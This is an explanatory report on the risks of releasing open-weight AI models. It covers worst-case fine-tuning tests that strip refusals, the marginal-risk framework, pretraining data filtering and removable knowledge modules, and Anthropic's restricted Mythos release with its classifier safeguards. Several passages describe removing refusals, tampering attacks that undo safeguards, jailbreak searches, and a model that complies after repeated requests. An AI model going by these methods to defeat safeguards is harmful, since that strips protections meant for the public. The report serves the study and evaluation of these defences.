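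Thinking Machines trained "helpful-only" variants of Inkling that comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them. These variants gave no new help with weapons or hacking tasks compared with existing open-weight models. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk to what those models already posed.

A worst-case test would be the wrong method for some of the harms the outside tests cover. A person in distress who talks to Inkling will usually be using the published version, with its safety training intact, so Handshake AI needed to study that version. The helpful-only variants are relevant to someone who intends harm and can either remove the refusals or download a copy with them already removed.

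Thinking Machines reports its worst-case test in much less detail than OpenAI does, giving no scores and not naming the models it used for comparison. Willison observed that Inkling's model card, the document describing a model and its tests, was much shorter than usual for an American AI company. Thinking Machines also describes training its helpful-only variants to comply but not to become better at biology or hacking, so they represent a weaker attacker than OpenAI's retrained model. The lack of this extra training may matter less than it appears to, because OpenAI attributed most of its model's gains in biology to removing refusals and adding a web browser.

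In both cases the developer designed the test, chose the comparison and decided whether the result was good enough. Outsiders can check more of this work with an open model than with a closed one, because anyone with the money and expertise can download gpt-oss or Inkling and try to make it more dangerous than its developer did. But the weights are already public by then, so a researcher who succeeds can only show that the release was a mistake.

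### How to measure the risk a release adds

Both companies relied on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 co-authors developed the framework for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. They argued that researchers studying the dangers of open models often failed to consider what people could already do without them. For example, a model that gives accurate information about a virus adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

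Their framework has six steps, which they illustrate with the use of AI to find flaws in software:

1. **Threat.** Identify who might misuse the model, and how. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to governments.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how serious the threat is without open models. Attackers have long had automatic tools for finding flaws, some of them free.
3. **Existing defences.** Establish how people already protect themselves. Companies search their own code for flaws, pay outsiders to report them, and use several layers of protection so that a single flaw is not enough.
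4. **Added risk.** Look for evidence that open models make the problem worse. In February 2024 Kapoor and the co-authors knew of no case in which an attacker had succeeded in automating the search with an open model.
5. **Ease of defence.** Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk. They can use the same models to find and fix flaws first.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the answer depends on. In this case, defenders must keep better access to the best tools than attackers have, and must spend money on using them.

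They judged the marginal risk to be low. The steps are still useful, but the evidence has changed a great deal. Thinking Machines notes that in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. An open model with the same ability would require a new answer at the fourth step, and probably at the fifth.

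Kapoor, Bommasani and the others applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six could still be correct, but they were not enough to show that open models had increased the risk. OpenAI's and Thinking Machines' tests are incomplete in a different way. They compare what models can do, which gives evidence for the fourth step, but they give much less evidence about existing defences or how easily defenders could adapt. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they counted only test scores, not factors such as how easily someone could run or retrain the model.

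The framework's creators point out that it has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and that it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of. A developer could therefore follow every step correctly and still not know whether to release the weights.

Marginal risk quickly became the usual way to discuss open models. NTIA used it in its 2024 report, and the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness this way. Much of its appeal is practical, because a developer can test whether its model answers virology questions better than one already on the internet, even though nobody can say with confidence how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is.

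### Small additions accumulate

The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues, objects that every release in a series can pass this comparison while the total risk keeps growing. The same objection came up with Kimi K3.

Suppose that the most dangerous open-weight model has a risk level of 100, and that developers accept any release that raises the level by no more than 5 percent. If each release adds the full 5 percent, the first brings the level to 105, the second to 110.25, and the tenth to about 163. Every developer can truthfully report that its model added only 5 percent. After fifteen releases the risk has more than doubled, even though no one decided that doubling it was acceptable.

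Real releases will not follow such a smooth curve, and a 5 percent rise in a test score need not mean 5 percent more harm. A model that is no better than its predecessors may add almost no harm, however many developers publish similar ones, but a small improvement could add a great deal if it supplied the last missing step in an attack.

The baseline has clearly been rising in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests, neither gpt-oss nor the closed o3 could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in government tests. The tests were different, so the scores can't be used to measure the size of the improvement. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching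 up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A developer that compares its next model with the best open one is therefore using a baseline that changes every few months.

Open models can also help developers build later models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final training phase. An earlier release can therefore improve the next model as well as make it look less dangerous by comparison.

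Developers of closed models use similar reasoning about their competitors. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the 13 safety frameworks that AI organisations had published by October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if a competitor released a model of High capability without comparable protections, as long as this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the competitor. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

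### Fixed baselines and absolute thresholds

One fix is to measure every model against the same starting point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Only the second baseline changes when somebody releases a new model. In the invented example, a rule that no release may exceed the original level by more than 25 percent would allow the fourth model, at about 122, and block the fifth, at about 128.

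Developers can put this into practice, though it takes more work than comparing test scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) begins by estimating how likely an attack would be, and how much damage it would do, if nobody used language models. These estimates come from historical records, case studies and experts. Researchers then estimate how much AI use changes each figure. The results depend on the quality of these estimates, and biological attacks have been so rare that there is little history to work from.

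Another fix is an absolute threshold, a level of danger above which nobody should publish a model, whatever else is available. OpenAI's High level works roughly like this, since the help a model gives novices is no less dangerous when a competitor offers the same help. The level is not completely absolute, because its definition still refers to what novices could do without the model.

An absolute threshold would also avoid a weakness of percentages. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. Two releases that each increase a risk by 5 percent may therefore call for different decisions, depending on how many people the original risk affects.

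The difficulty is choosing a threshold that others can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored AI companies on how well they define the risk they are willing to accept in terms that outsiders can verify, and every company scored below 25 percent. A threshold such as "meaningful help to novices" leaves a lot to the judgement of the developer, who usually wants to release the model.

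Supporters of open weights can reasonably object to both repairs. Suppose the level has already reached 163 because other developers ignored the rule. Under a fixed baseline, a responsible developer with a model at that level must withhold the weights, even though an attacker can download another developer's model. The rule would deprive honest users of a useful alternative and might prevent very little harm.

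A second, equally dangerous model can still add risk. Williams and colleagues point out that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, and that an attacker may be able to combine two models with slightly different strengths. The new model might also be cheaper to run or easier to retrain. These effects weaken the objection but don't remove it, because an existing alternative still matters a great deal for a rare and deliberate attack, where one capable model may be enough.

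A fixed limit therefore works best if developers agree on it before anyone has crossed it, and if most of those able to cross it take part. A single company can't keep the total risk down by refusing to publish. But if every company publishes for that reason, the total risk keeps rising even though each company is only following the others.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons between one open-weight release and the previous one, calling them a "slippery slope". Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI similarly warned that a series of open releases could reach High or even higher levels without any obvious jump, and recommended that developers consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss by comparing it with o3 as well as with other open models. Thinking Machines based its conclusion about Inkling mainly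 on comparisons with existing open-weight models, so its assessment is more vulnerable to risk accumulating across releases. The company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models become more capable.

### Few developers meet RAND's standards

OpenAI published its method partly so that other developers could use it. A May 2026 review by the research organisation RAND, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, suggests that developers still test open models poorly. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing tests suit closed models and do not account for the particular risks of publishing weights. They proposed four standards and applied them to developers' evaluations of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one of the 37 model families met all four, and most met none.

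The finding means that the public usually has little evidence about whether a model family is dangerous. It doesn't show that 36 of the families were dangerous, because a weak model can be harmless even if nobody has tested it properly, and a developer may run tests that it never publishes. The lack of evidence also makes marginal risk harder to assess. If a developer compares its model with existing open models that nobody has tested in their worst form, it doesn't really know the level of risk it is comparing against.

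Competition may explain part of the gap. A worst-case test takes time, specialist staff and computing power, and a company that finds a serious problem may have to cancel the release. A company can still wait. Thinking Machines announced Inkling-Small, a version with 276 billion weights, alongside Inkling but did not publish its weights until testing was complete.

### The same test needs different thresholds

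Testing can be partly separated from the release decision, because a developer can run a worst-case fine-tuning test without publishing the model afterwards. OpenAI was already applying much the same procedure to open and closed models when it used a version of the closed o3 without refusals as a comparison for gpt-oss in biology. A regulator could require every developer of a sufficiently capable model to remove the model's refusals, try to increase its dangerous abilities and report the results.

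For a closed model, the result shows what an attacker could obtain after defeating the refusals and escaping the developer's monitoring, or after stealing the weights. If the model is open, anyone with enough skill and computing power can obtain the same thing as soon as the weights are public. In the earlier invented example, determined misusers succeeded 50 times as often with the open model, so each success would have to do one-fiftieth as much damage for the expected harm to be equal.

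OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2025 fit this reasoning. It treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system, as having High capability in biology and released it with safeguards that the company could run and update. For gpt-oss, it was reassured by evidence that even a retrained version remained below High. A developer that applied the closed model's higher limit to open weights would have to rely on safeguards that a downloaded model does not have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends lower capability thresholds for open weights, along with worst-case tests and regular reviews of cumulative risk.

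The threshold can have more than two settings. Thinking Machines treats fine-tuning through an API as a middle stage, in which the company can monitor how customers use the model and end their access. It might be acceptable to offer a model this way when its weights are too dangerous to publish, or to limit it to a few vetted researchers when it is too dangerous for the general public. The company has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or what should stop it.

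This also matters for Amodei's proposal to require tests of open and closed models alike. If the law set a single limit on dangerous capability, a limit strict enough to protect the public from an open release would block closed models that their developers can control fairly well, while a limit suited to closed models would let developers publish weights that nobody could control afterwards. A common test can avoid both errors only if the limit depends on how the developer intends to release the model.

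## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Open-weight models would not need such strict capability limits if they had a safeguard that lasted after publication. The best candidate so far is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the published model has none for a misuser to extract. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea on weapons-related biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The researchers worked mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and publishes open models, and at the UK AI Security Institute.

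### How the filter worked

The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on the whole collection, and the others on versions without the documents most relevant to biological weapons. All the models had the same design and amount of training, so differences between them should come mainly from the missing documents.

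The filter had two stages. The researchers first used another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to list technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. A simple program then searched the training data for these terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them, about 92 percent of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier (a program trained to sort text) evaluated the other 8 percent or so in context, so that a harmless article that mentioned pathogens could stay. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

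O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong and a weak filter. The strong filter removed every document the word search had caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase, which used more specialised text. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96 percent.

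To measure what the models knew, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to weapons work. One question asks which viruses can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A model can beat chance on such tests without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, while random guessing among four options would score 25. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others.

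On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but some knowledge or test-taking skill remained. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of 53 academic subjects, reading comprehension and everyday common sense. But the models were fairly weak, and the researchers had not trained them to hold a conversation. A more capable model might lose something that these tests would miss.

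### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. This took about 10,000 steps, each of which adjusted the weights after a small batch of examples. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training.

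One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous subject. As long as nobody altered the weights, it worked about as well as filtering. But it soon failed under retraining, even on Wikipedia articles with no dangerous content. Retraining on the same articles did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked, so a company that adapts a filtered model for harmless work is unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

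Tamper-resistant training methods have done much worse. Outside testers can usually undo them within several hundred steps, although Casper and colleagues note that their inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, but this slowed relearning slightly at best and often raised the models' test scores.

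Resisting 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is an improvement, but it is still not much of an obstacle, because the attack took only about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and material on real weapons could be harder to assemble. Nobody has yet measured how good an attacker's data would have to be.

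This suggests that filtering protects best against novices. A trained biologist could choose the right papers and check what the retrained model had learned, while a novice would need much of the missing expertise just to assemble the data. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is also about novices, so the protection is useful even if it would not stop a government laboratory.

### Why ignorance lasts longer than refusal

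A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Later training mainly changes how it uses that knowledge. A model trained to refuse questions about a virus still has whatever it learned about the virus, so an attacker only needs to stop it from refusing. Training it on a few examples of compliance can be enough.

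An attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing facts. This takes many more examples than restoring a suppressed ability, and it requires documents that contain those facts.

Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, is closer to refusal training than to filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared unlearning with filtering in models with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning, a model recovered its knowledge of biology from 13 million tokens of retraining on the subject, while models that had never seen the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million. The unlearning method had apparently hidden much of the knowledge without removing it.

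The same reasoning helps explain where filtering fails. O'Brien and colleagues suspect a model can learn a tendency such as toxic language without precise facts, even when most of the obvious examples are missing. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has not had lasting effects on narrow scientific topics either. A developer may therefore have to remove much of a field to get lasting protection, which would make the model less useful to people in that field.

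The developer of a closed model can offer a separate version with the dangerous knowledge to people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. An open-weight developer cannot publish that version for them without giving it to everyone.

### When the missing knowledge is in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts that information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models performed well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than a model with only one of them. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who retrained the model and then supplied the abstract.

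The severity of this weakness depends on how hard the information is to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can search for a paper can also read it, so the model may add little. But a model could still help by explaining the paper or combining it with many others. Casper and colleagues think a model with no background in a subject may be worse at searching for information about it, as human beginners are. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

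The filter works the same way whether or not the developer releases the weights, but the form of release still matters. A closed developer can screen prompts for dangerous documents and control which sources the model may search. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a developer could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. Someone running a downloaded model, however, can connect it to any source they like.

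### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless science. Shilov and colleagues report that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier was set to catch 98 percent of the hazardous material, only 44 percent of what it flagged was hazardous. Filters also miss some hazardous material, because a dangerous passage may appear in an otherwise ordinary article.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out individual words and phrases instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. The training program skipped those tokens when adjusting the weights, and in one version also replaced them with a blank marker. In both versions, the model learned from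 the rest of the document as usual.

Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. With the medical tokens blanked out, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The model scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost a little general biology knowledge. Both kinds of filtering became more effective, relative to an unfiltered model, as the models grew.

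Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model needs knowledge of a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model trained with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training, but how well the combination works depends on the filtering method.

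### Modules that a developer can delete

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, a different way to separate dangerous knowledge from the rest of a model. Researchers at the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published the paper in July 2026. Amodei mentioned this research in his reply to the open letter as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

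GRAM adds small groups of extra weights, called modules, to each layer of a model, with one module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on general text, the main weights learn as usual. When it trains on virology, it predicts with both the main weights and the virology module, but training always updates the module and only sometimes updates the main weights. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, and the developer can remove it after training by deleting the module.

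With four modules, a single training run produces 16 possible versions of the model, because the developer can keep or delete each module separately. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version. A developer could give vetted laboratories access to the full model through its own service and publish the weights with the sensitive modules deleted. It would have to delete those modules rather than switch them off, because anyone who downloaded them could switch them back on.

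Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. They trained the model on 16 billion tokens of general data and about 40 million tokens for each subject. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering would have, and the model's general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

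GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels that marked sensitive texts from half of the training data. They scored each model by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to reach the same performance on the removed subjects, so a lower score means that less of the subject remains. GRAM scored 0.60 after the researchers deleted its modules, and a filtered model scored 0.85. Once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it apparently absorbs much of the unlabelled virology too. This matters because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

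The score measures how well a model predicts the next token, which partly explains why it was still 0.60 for a subject the researchers had tried to remove. A model that knows English and ordinary science can predict much of a virology paper without knowing any virology. The researchers did not test whether the remaining knowledge would help anyone carry out a dangerous task.

They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size, and larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject. But Roland and colleagues note in their blog post that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms. A large model could therefore still know enough virology to cause harm, even with its virology module deleted.

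The four studies used different retraining tests, so their results are hard to compare directly:

| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | Retraining test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Biology related to weapons | 305 million tokens | Withstood over ten times as much as safeguards added after training |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Until the knowledge returned | 85 to 92 million tokens with filtering, 13 million after unlearning |
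| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Until the knowledge returned | 13 times as many tokens with blanked-out words as after unlearning |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology and three others | About 0.5 million tokens per subject | About as resistant as filtering |

GRAM's retraining test was by far the easiest. It used about one six-hundredth as much text as O'Brien and colleagues did, so GRAM's resistance to a determined attacker is largely unknown. The researchers also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so.

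### Biology depends on facts, hacking on skill

Filtering looks more promising for biology than for cyberattacks. Thinking Machines suggests that much of biology depends on particular experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions make a procedure work. A model learns these findings from specific documents and cannot easily work them out by reasoning, so even a very capable model may not know them if those documents are left out of its training data.

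Hacking depends much more on general skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read code, understand what it does and notice where it could go wrong. Fixing the flaw takes the same skills. A developer could remove every article about cyberattacks and still have a model that is good at finding flaws, because it learned from ordinary code. Removing the ordinary code would make the model bad at programming, one of its main uses.

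Missing facts are also harder for a model to replace in biology than in hacking. A model can write an attack, run it against a test system, read the error message and try again within seconds, but checking a guess about a virus usually takes a laboratory and days or weeks of work.

OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning test of gpt-oss is consistent with this, since the model failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses that extra training did not fix. A later model that is better at long programming tasks would fail less often, even if its developer had filtered the hacking material out of its training data.

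Cybersecurity was one of the four subjects in the GRAM experiment, but the experiment does not settle the matter. The researchers filled the cybersecurity module with academic papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, and left 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code in the general training data. They showed that a developer can remove much of a model's ability to predict security papers, but did not test whether the model could still break into a computer. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills as closely connected as attacking and defending software. Anthropic concedes that some dangerous abilities may be impossible to separate from general knowledge.

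The division between the two fields is not absolute. Some steps in a cyberattack depend on obscure facts, such as the details of an unusual industrial control system, which a developer might be able to filter out. In biology, Thinking Machines accepts that a model with strong general reasoning may work out some of what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might also learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from a handful of examples in a prompt. Filtering could then become less effective above a certain model size, although so far it has become more effective with each increase in size.

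### No published test near the frontier

The largest model in these experiments has 6.9 billion weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many, and Kimi K3 about 400 times as many. The trends in the small models are encouraging, but these models have very few of the capabilities that make a frontier model dangerous.

The best evidence from a larger model is less encouraging. OpenAI limited the biology in gpt-oss's training data and saw no obvious benefit. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of a filter matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish enough of them to show why one filter worked and another did not. Testing alternatives is also expensive, because a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and fixing it could mean retraining the model from scratch.

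None of the experiments measured how many real attempts at misuse a filter would prevent. For novices who want help with biology, filtering might come close to the 98 percent needed in the earlier invented example, but it would probably fall far short for skilled hackers.

### Few developers report lasting safeguards

Casper and colleagues also read the technical documents for the most popular 2025 releases from ten organisations. These were the organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that released a general-purpose model that year. Six of the ten mentioned choosing training data for safety. The documents for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 covered this in one to three sentences, while those for IBM's Granite 3.3 had a whole section on it. DeepSeek-R1's documents did not mention it. Some of the six described choosing only the data used after pretraining, which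 probably protects much less against tampering than filtering the pretraining data.

None of the ten reported training designed to resist tampering, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what its model could do after tampering. Some developers may have taken precautions they did not report.

Developers have weak commercial reasons to do more. A filter costs little to run, but it takes work to design, it can make the model worse at biology, and most of the benefit goes to people who are not the developer's customers. The code and models from *Deep Ignorance* are public, so developers who want to try filtering can build on them.

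## Claude Mythos Preview: what restricted access achieved

Filtering a model's training data probably does little to limit its hacking ability, which depends on general coding skill. A developer can instead control who uses the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose closed model that it decided not to offer to the public.

### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the company's reasons for restricting access. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and writing code that uses them to break into systems or crash them. The company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. It also expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

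Through Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers*, Willison (2026) wrote that the restriction sounded necessary.

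The early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

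Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

### How large the jump in ability was

Anthropic had an interest in describing its model as uniquely powerful, so outside measurements matter. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them and reaches a different conclusion about each.

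Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 tests into one index for exploitation. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who had considered the two models equal were often looking at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

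The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

The gain in finding flaws is much less certain. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262 percent more in May. Mythos Preview may have caused the rise, but so may the sudden, large increase in what the organisations spent on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

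Mythos Preview's results on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this doubt. Curl's maintainers had already checked the code with several other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw that those tools had missed. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in this work is raising fewer false alarms, which saves human reviewers a lot of time.

If Epoch AI is right, much of Project Glasswing's benefit could have come from paying defenders to use models that were already on sale. The restriction mattered more for exploitation, where Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of those models and wide access would have helped attackers most.

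### The public version

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. It sold the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against its use for hacking, while the Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which did not have those safeguards.

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. If a request appears to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

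With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers. Outside testers separately spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would defeat the safeguards on a wide range of tasks. They found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a short trial.

These safeguards allowed Anthropic to lift its ban on public use and block only certain requests. An open-weight developer could not do the same, because its users can run the model without such filters.

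The US government soon used Anthropic's control of the model to restrict who could use it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that an order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that to comply, the company had to disable both models for everyone. Officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. It objected that the government's letter gave no specifics, and asked for a process set out in law.

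Access returned at the end of June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back first, and that Anthropic promised to let the government test future models before release. The episode shows that someone other than the developer can decide to withdraw a closed model on evidence the public never sees.

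In October Anthropic replaced the original partner list with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

### How far behind open models are

A restriction like this protects people only until someone publishes a model with similar abilities. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures this lag for hacking.

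AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each on a specific skill such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. A technically minded beginner could manage the easiest tasks, while the eight hardest normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task.

The other kind was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from beginning to end. The main one, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

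AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the older closed models that had done about equally well.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on the 70 tasks | Closest closed model on the simulated attack | Cost of a full-length attempt at the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | $46 |
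| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The open models were also cheaper than Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which cost about $85 per full-length attempt. Safeguards had little effect. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

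CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives some independent support because it used different tests.

AISI attaches several caveats. It gives the simulated attacks less weight than the 70 tasks because it has only a few of them and can't tell, when a model stalls partway, whether the model lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. The simulated networks have no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. The results cover only hacking, and the lag in biology could be quite different.

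GLM-5.2 matched only closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before the jump in April. AISI warns that this result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 percent and Mythos Preview at 57 percent.

### How long the head start could last

Adding four to seven months to the April announcement suggests that an open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. But Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend. If open models keep to their earlier pace, they will need those extra months too and would catch up between March and June 2027. Both ranges are rough because the pace may change, and the second also depends on Epoch AI's seven-month estimate, which could be as low as three months or as high as 13.

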